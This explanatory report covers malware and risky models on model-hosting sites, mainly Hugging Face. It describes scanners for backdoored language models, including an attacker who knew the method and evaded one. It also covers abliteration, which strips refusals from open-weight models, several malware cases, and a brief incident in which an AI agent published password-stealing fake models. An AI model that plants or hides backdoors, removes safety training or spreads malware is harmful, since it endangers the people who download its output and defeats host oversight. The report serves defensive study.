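Microsoft's scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. It prompts the model with markers from its chat template until the model repeats fragments of that training data. It then picks out recurring strings and measures how strongly each one draws the model's attention and narrows its range of answers. The scanner outputs a ranked list of possible triggers, and the user does not need to know in advance what the backdoor does.

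According to Khilar, the best scanner that runs the model found 36 of 41 backdoors with no false alarms. Such scanners have more trouble when the trigger does not always produce the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first step on a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, and only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor.

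Khilar's own method examines the weights without running the suspect model. It compares them with the original model's weights and with those of a few harmless retrained versions, then ranks pieces of text by how unusually the suspect model's retraining affected them. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked piece was part of the real trigger. When Khilar acted as an attacker who knew the method, the method found none of 16 triggers, although at least 12 of those backdoors still worked.

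Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner that combines several kinds of evidence. The scanner labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored", but it labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models.

| Method | What the tester needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scanner that runs the model, as Khilar reports | The weights | 36 of 41 | None |
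| Khilar's reading of the weights | The weights, the original model and several clean retrained versions | 14 of 14 ordinary ones; 0 of 16 from an attacker who knew the method | 0 of 6 clean models |
| Tanveer's scanner | The weights; the original model is optional | 4 of 5 | None labelled "backdoored", but all 17 clean models "suspicious" |
| Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor | The commands that an agent tries to run | All, but only one kind of harmful command | 1.73% of legitimate commands |

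A host could use Tanveer's "backdoored" label as a reason to investigate, but the scanner cleared none of the harmless models. Khilar's test raised no false alarms on six clean models, although a true rate of nearly 40% could still produce that result by chance. Khilar's models were also small, mostly under a billion parameters.

The fourth method protects people after they have downloaded a model by checking each command before the agent runs it. Pallakonda and colleagues also describe an audit in which a host trains a harmless model with the same recipe as the suspect model and compares their weights. The host would need to get the recipe from the publisher, and a dishonest publisher could supply a false one.

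Better scanners may still be unable to detect some backdoors. Khilar summarises mathematical proofs that, in some kinds of neural network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical examination of the weights would reveal. The proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. It is less clear whether an attacker could do the same by training a language model on poisoned examples, and at least one researcher argues that they could not.

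### Models that no longer refuse

Developers train most chat models to refuse requests for help with crimes or weapons, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal activity largely determines whether it refuses. People now use this finding to switch refusals off, a process called "abliteration". Heretic, a free tool by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, does this with a command or two.

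NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published in Transformer, reported that in July more than 6,500 models, about 0.2% of those on the site, had tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored".

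10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives a higher figure, 12,360 repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026, because it also counts datasets and copies that may lack those tags. Of these, 3,471 were original models and 8,164 were compressed copies. People published about 89 new originals a month before Heretic came out in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

A host can find most models with modified safety training without a scanner, because their publishers disclose the modification. For the rest, *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) looks for signs of modification in a model's internal activity. The study covered 14 models, and two that had supposedly undergone the same process differed in their internal activity.

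### What Hugging Face's policy bans

Hugging Face's content policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a record of the policy from May 2026. Hugging Face can remove such content or close the account. It also reserves the right to moderate further kinds of content as machine learning develops, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

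Whether the ban applies depends largely on the word "designed". A general model without refusals will write malware if someone asks, but it will also write a poem or explain a medicine, and its publisher may not have had any of these uses in mind. If someone markets the same model for cyberattacks, they have stated a purpose, and the ban seems to apply.

Hugging Face has not applied that distinction consistently. In early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, whose name said it was for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that other models by the same publisher were still available, including another GLM-5.3 without safeguards, although users had to accept conditions to get its files. That model may have stayed up because its name did not mention attacks. But a different publisher's GLM-5.3 also stayed up, even though its page said that it was built for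 offensive cybersecurity and that testers had used it to produce working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Transformer's questions about why it had removed one and not the others.

### The cases for removal and for leaving them up

Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Transformer that such a collection is "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks offering the finished models to everyone is different. The models are also becoming more capable. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 exploited known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safeguards.

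There is some evidence of misuse. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend such models, and classed 411, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. It could not tell whether the others had good or bad purposes. NPR reports that a cybercrime forum user recommended Heretic to someone who wanted help with scam calls. Nobody knows how common such misuse is, because the models run on people's own computers.

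Weidmann says that removing refusals "turns a model into an answering machine". He compares AI models to search engines, which criminals also use, and objects to a few large companies deciding what everyone may ask. He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. His argument is strongest for questions with no obvious victim, and does less to justify a model that its publisher markets for its ability to write ransomware.

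Security workers also have a use for these models. World Wide Technology, an IT company, publishes an abliterated Qwen model on Hugging Face through its cyber range, where people practise attack and defence. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) describes a similar need at Hugging Face in July 2026, when the guardrails of American models hampered the company's response to an attack by an AI agent and it turned to a Chinese open model. That is a good reason to keep less cautious models available for emergencies, but a weaker reason to give everyone a model that never refuses.

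Another objection is that removal achieves little. According to 10a Labs, deleting an original model leaves its compressed copies in other accounts and on Ollama. Buyers may also no longer need a download, since SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that sells access through a web browser.

But removal might do more if it targeted the accounts that make the compressed copies. 10a Labs found that three accounts made 52% of those on Hugging Face, so a host that acted against them would reach about half of the copies. One of the three has since disappeared from the site. These accounts also convert ordinary models, and for one of them uncensored models made up only 6% of the output, so closing the accounts would remove many harmless files too.

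GitHub's *Active Malware or Exploits* policy restricts content that attackers are using GitHub itself to deliver. GitHub usually requires a login to access such content and removes it entirely only as a last resort. It does not try to purge material that has both good and bad uses. Most models without refusals would stay up under such a rule. Requiring a login would not stop a criminal, but it would give the host a record of who downloaded what.

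### Whether any host tests behaviour before release

App stores judge what a program is for, as when Apple's reviewers compare an app with its description. Some software stores also judge what a program can produce. Adobe's *Content Requirements* forbid plug-ins that "contain or generate" potentially malicious code. Applied literally to language models, that rule would exclude nearly every capable one, since most can write harmful code if asked in the right way.

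No large AI host publicly documents testing how models behave before it publishes them. Microsoft offers scans of prominent models in its Foundry catalogue, but these are for malware. OpenMMLab's human review covers only its small collection. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) states that the risks of AI models need more analysis than those of static content, but it describes discussion between users and publishers, with no test before publication.

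Spaces would be easier to test than downloadable models, because they run on Hugging Face's own servers. In June 2026, AI Forensics, a European non-profit, gave nine popular image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked for a topless version. Seven complied, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, and only 3% of the Spaces in the wider audit moderated their output. Paul Bouchaud, the lead researcher, told IBTimes UK that the platform itself applied no safeguards and left them to each developer (*Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes*). Hugging Face disputes this, saying that the researchers' methods produced many false positives and gave a distorted picture of the site, according to Ubiratã Online's *Hugging Face sob fogo cruzado*.

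A host could send each newly uploaded language model a fixed set of harmful requests and record how many it refused. The study of internal activity used 20 requests per model, which would take little computing time for a small model. The result would be useful as a label but a poor basis for a ban, because base models, which developers publish before any safety training, would also fail, and researchers rely on them. A model with a hidden trigger would pass, because it refuses harmful requests normally until the trigger appears.

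## What hosts do after a malicious upload is reported

Some harmful uploads pass every check a host runs, and people's safety then depends on someone noticing and reporting them. The case for publishing uploads immediately rests on the assumption that quick removal largely makes up for the lack of review. How well this works depends on how long a bad upload stays online before anyone finds it and how much harm removal can still prevent.

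### Reporting a repository on Hugging Face

A visitor can report a Hugging Face repository from the menu on its page. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the form offers "ethical issue", "legal issue", "not working" and "other" as reasons. It has no option for malware, so someone reporting malware has to choose one of these and explain the problem in the description.

The report then opens a public discussion. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* explains that the discussion appears in the repository's community tab, where both the owner and the company's staff can respond. That suits a complaint about a missing licence or a biased dataset, which an honest owner may be glad to fix. With malware, later visitors may read the warning before staff have acted, but the attacker can also see that someone has found the file.

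People can also write to Hugging Face privately. In Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn of teenage celebrities?*, spokesperson Brigitte Tousignant advised people to report harmful content on the site or email its safety address. She did not answer when asked whether the company also looks for such content itself. Security companies tend to contact the security team directly, as HiddenLayer did about the fake Privacy Filter.

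Hugging Face staff can hide a page without deleting it. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a staff member, no-mad, told the owner of a Space that, after a private report, the company had flagged it because of the images in its gallery. The owner could still open and edit the Space, and staff would restore it once the owner had removed the images or added safeguards. In its content policy, the company promises "immediate action" on clear violations, according to ConductAtlas. It can remove the content and suspend the account, and an owner who disagrees can complain to a legal address.

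The policy also forbids "excessive bulk activity", which it treats as spam. Staff can therefore remove thousands of near-identical pages without first proving that any of them leads to malware.

Publishers have a less obvious way to contest a scanner's flag they think is wrong. In the forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, someone from CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg, asked how to contest an "unsafe" label on the centre's models. The reply began "I don't know much about the procedures" and pointed to the page on pickle scanning, which gives an email address. Most hobbyists probably would not know how to contest a label either.

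### GitHub, PyPI and npm

GitHub also lets visitors report a repository or an account, and its staff can disable either. PyPI and npm, which distribute Python and JavaScript packages, have forms for reporting malware.

PyPI can quarantine a suspicious package. The files stay on its servers, but nobody can install them while staff investigate. A mistaken quarantine is easy to reverse, so staff can act before they are certain.

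npm does more for people who have already installed something. GitHub, which owns npm, lists malicious packages in a public database, and a command in the npm program compares a project's packages with that list. A developer who installed a package before its removal can therefore find out later. Hugging Face documents nothing similar for models. It could email the accounts that downloaded a file, but many people download models without logging in.

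GitLab, another code host, has a staff member on call for urgent reports. Its handbook page *Trust & Safety Team* defines a report as urgent if the abuse could disrupt GitLab's service or cause the company serious legal, financial or reputational damage. The definition does not mention harm to people who download a file, although a serious case would presumably threaten the company's reputation too.

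### Published response times

PyPI reported in its review of 2025 that its staff handled most malware reports within a day. GitHub publishes counts of copyright and government takedowns, but these do not show how quickly it removes malware. Hugging Face does not appear to publish counts or response times for malware.

The Digital Services Act, a European law, may eventually fill some of this gap because it requires online services to publish moderation data at least once a year, including the number of reports they received and the median time they took to act. The first transparency reports in a common format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). Hugging Face (2023), which describes itself as based in the United States and France, commented on the plans for these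 transparency reports.

A median removal time would not include the time before anyone reports an upload, which is often much longer. The security company Aikido found 42 phishing pages (fake login pages that collect passwords) among Hugging Face's Spaces on 16 October 2026 and told Hugging Face the same day. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands*, all 42 were offline by 29 October, so the last took up to 13 days to go offline. Twenty-three were more than a year old, and the oldest dated from April 2025. Aikido cautioned that a page may have stopped catching victims long before it disappeared.

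At least 29 of the pages showed signs of having been built with DeepSite, Hugging Face's AI tool for building websites. Attackers had asked it, for example, to make a page reject the first password so that the victim would enter it again. Hugging Face could check such requests as people make them, without waiting for a report. Aikido recommended that platforms screen new pages that collect logins and send those logins to messaging services.

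Hugging Face has also acted within hours. On 24 November JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake models that stole passwords and keys. The agent had leaked its operator's keys by testing one of the models on its own machine. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog saw no sign of a real victim.

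### TrustBastion

TrustBastion was a fake security app for Android phones. Bitdefender's *Android Trojan Campaign Uses Hugging Face Hosting for RAT Payload Delivery* suggests that most victims saw an advert claiming that their phone had a virus. The app contained nothing obviously dangerous, but once installed it displayed an update notice that resembled one from Google Play and downloaded a second app from a dataset repository on Hugging Face. The second app persuaded users to let it watch and control the screen, and showed fake versions of payment apps such as Alipay and WeChat to collect passwords.

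The attackers used Hugging Face because security software often flags downloads from unknown websites but seldom flags those from well-known ones. One new version every 15 minutes would come to about 2,800 in 29 days, but the repository had more than 6,000 commits, or about one every seven minutes. Perhaps each new version took two commits, or the pace varied.

Whatever the explanation, the pace was a warning sign that a host could have noticed without recognising the malware. Some legitimate projects update their data around the clock, but few replace an Android app each time. A host could have asked a person to review any new repository that did.

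The repository stayed online for more than a month and disappeared at the end of December 2025. Bitdefender does not say who took it down. Soon afterwards another repository appeared with an app called Premium Club, which had the same code but different icons. Bitdefender contacted Hugging Face shortly before publishing its findings in January 2026, and Hugging Face quickly removed the malicious datasets. Nobody has published the number of downloads or infected phones.

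### The fake Qwen2 model

On 27 March 2026 someone uploaded a pickle file containing a reverse shell to Hugging Face, along with a configuration file that described a Qwen2 language model. A reverse shell makes the victim's computer connect to an attacker's, so that the attacker can type commands on it. Ali and Case found the pickle file three days later, and it was one of the two real attacks in ModelShield's first scan.

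According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), the repository had 108 downloads and 12 commits, all made in the first two days. Each commit should have triggered a scan, but on 30 March, almost two days after the last commit, every scanner on the page still showed either "No issue" or "Queued".

The file was about 10 KB, while a model like the one described would need around 300 MB. A host could compare the two sizes without analysing any code, though it would have to allow for repositories that hold only part of a model. Attackers could get around this check by padding the file with useless data, so it would mainly catch careless ones.

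Hugging Face removed the repository after the report. The published timeline doesn't include the removal date, so the response could have taken an hour or several days. The 108 downloads probably included automated copies. PyTorch's weights-only loading would probably have blocked the file.

The researchers also reported the case to Amazon, because the attacker's server ran in Amazon's cloud. Shutting down the server could help people Hugging Face can no longer reach, because the copies of the file on their computers would have nothing to connect to. It is not publicly known whether Amazon shut it down.

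### The game-cheat pages

The 3,501 Spaces that JFrog found at the end of November 2026 were the latest stage of a campaign that had already continued after one removal. GitHub had deleted about 500 repositories and the accounts behind them, but the attackers then created a new repository about every half minute, fast enough to replace the 500 in roughly four hours.

The attackers had prepared for removals differently on each site. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware Lures* (2026), the 1,559 GitHub repositories belonged to 1,557 accounts, all registered in mid-November, so closing an account usually removed only one page. On Hugging Face, the attackers had about 20 Spaces on each of 175 accounts. Closing one of those accounts would remove far more pages, but most of the accounts dated from 2025, and JFrog suspects that the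 attackers had stolen some of them. If so, closing the stolen accounts would also lock out their real owners.

TechRadar reports that JFrog counted at least three waves. The researchers think the attackers expected each page to last only a couple of days. Faster removal would shorten that, but the attackers can create a new page with almost no effort. Limits on creating pages might do more. If Hugging Face allowed each account five new Spaces a day, the 175 accounts could have published at most 875 that day instead of 3,501. Few honest users need more than five, and those who do could ask for an exception. The attackers could respond by stealing or registering more accounts, but that would take some effort.

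The attackers also imitated the labels that hosts use to reassure people. On the outside website, they displayed a badge with the claim that none of 72 antivirus programs had found a problem, but provided no scan report to support it.

After JFrog's report, Hugging Face disabled the Spaces. GitHub was still investigating in early December. It had faced a similar campaign in July, when the security company Arctic Wolf found 292 repositories impersonating well-known brands. Help Net Security's *Threat actor impersonated hundreds of brands on GitHub to push infostealer malware* (2026) described the response as "reactive whack-a-mole". When TechRadar published *Hundreds of GitHub repos found posing as real software to push malware*, GitHub had removed most of the repositories, but some were still active.

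### Five cases compared

The table adds the fake Privacy Filter and the five GGUF repositories that Malspark found.

| Case | Time online | Downloads | Who found it | What the host did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustBastion, late 2025 | More than a month, then a second repository | Not published | Bitdefender | Hugging Face removed the datasets after Bitdefender contacted it |
| Fake Qwen2 model, March 2026 | At least three days | 108 | Ali and Case | Hugging Face removed the repository after their report |
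| Fake Privacy Filter, May 2026 | Roughly 18 hours | About 244,000, almost certainly inflated | HiddenLayer | Hugging Face removed the repository after the report |
| Malspark's five repositories, November 2026 | A few days to two weeks | 2,428 when Malspark reported them | Malspark | Hugging Face disabled all five within two days of publication |
| Game-cheat pages, November 2026 | One or two days for the newest wave | Not published | JFrog | Hugging Face disabled the Spaces; GitHub had removed an earlier wave |

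The range for Malspark's repositories is wide because published upload dates differ. KIberblick gives 22 and 24 November for the two that contained a trojan, while HeadTopics, summarising a Japanese report, gives 14 and 16 November.

Outside researchers found the malware in all five cases. A case usually becomes public when a security company writes about it, so the table may miss malware that Hugging Face found itself and removed without an announcement. The same selection affects the times online, because the table also leaves out uploads that nobody has noticed, some of which may have been on the site for years.

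In three of the five cases, the malicious upload was available for more than a day or two before anyone reported it, so even an instant response to the report would not have prevented most of the exposure. Review before release would have prevented it only if the reviewers had recognised the malware, and Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the fake Qwen2 model. Keeping files private until every scan had finished would have helped in that case, because some scans never finished, but it would also have held back files from honest publishers whose scans got stuck.

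### What a takedown does not reach

Removing a malicious file stops new downloads from that host but doesn't delete the copies people already have. Hugging Face's download software stores files on the user's computer to avoid fetching them again. Companies also keep their own copies of models, and some, such as Ant Group, copy large parts of Hugging Face.

Nobody automatically tells people who downloaded a malicious file before its removal that it was dangerous. HiddenLayer wrote that it was publishing its findings partly to warn anyone who might have downloaded the files, and so did Ali and Case. But someone who downloaded a model months ago is unlikely to read a security company's blog, and the host may be the only organisation with a record of the download.

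Copies also turn up on other hosts, as one of Malspark's trojan files did on Ollama. People sometimes move files to another host on purpose. In 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, which many users had used to make sexual images without consent. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Civitai's users organised to save the models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face. Civitai had made this easier by announcing the ban and giving uploaders a short time before it removed the models.

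Hosts could share the hashes of files they remove. A shared list would have identified the copy on Ollama at once, because its hash matched. It would not have helped against TrustBastion, whose files changed every few minutes. Hosts would also still have to decide whether to remove a model whose only fault is that it never refuses a request, and they agree about this much less readily than about trojans.

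Some attackers spread their operations across hosts. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes an npm package that fetched its malware from Hugging Face. Later versions also sent stolen data to private Hugging Face datasets. Removing the package from npm would leave the malware on Hugging Face for another package to use, and if Hugging Face removed the malware, the package could fetch it from somewhere else. To stop the whole operation, the two companies would have to share what they had found.

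The game-cheat malware was built to survive takedowns. It looked up its control server's address in a small program on the Ethereum blockchain, where neither Hugging Face nor GitHub can delete anything. The attackers had changed that address 14 times.

When malware depends on the host, however, a takedown can affect computers already infected. Unit 42 found that Blitz, a Windows program hidden in game cheats, contacted a Hugging Face Space to fetch more malware and receive instructions. Hugging Face later locked the account, according to Gurucul's *Blitz malware* (2025). That cut infected computers off from the Space but did not remove Blitz from them. In the npm case, Hugging Face could do something similar by closing the datasets, and their contents might help it identify and warn victims.

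### Removing software from people's devices

A model host cannot delete or block files that people have already downloaded, whereas Google and Apple can do this to installed apps.

TrustBastion involved both kinds of company. Bitdefender notes that victims installed the app from outside Google Play, so the store never checked it. Their phones still had other defences, including Play Protect. Hugging Face could stop distributing the second app but could not remove it from phones.

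Criminals can also evade protections on the device. In a pilot programme in Thailand and some other countries, Google blocks suspicious apps that request risky permissions, such as access to text messages. ThaiCERT's *Android Droppers Evolve Beyond Banking Trojans to Spread SMS Stealers and Spyware* reports that criminals responded by publishing apps that request no risky permissions at first, then download the malware when the user presses "Update". TrustBastion worked similarly.

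A weaker version of this power might be possible for models. Hugging Face maintains the transformers library, which could compare each file's hash with a list of known malware before opening it. The check would cover copies already on a user's disk and copies from other hosts. It would not have protected the victims of the fake Privacy Filter, who ran a script themselves. Programs such as llama.cpp would need their own check, and people who work offline would have an out-of-date list.

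The main objection to a Hugging Face blocklist is that it would let one company stop a model from loading on other people's computers. People who disagree with Hugging Face about which models it should host would have reason to fear that the list would grow beyond malware. The company could reduce that risk by publishing the list, restricting it to files that attack the user's computer, and letting users override a warning. npm's check is milder because it only reports a malicious package and leaves the developer to remove it. Even a check like that would let people who downloaded the fake Qwen2 model in March find out that it was malicious.
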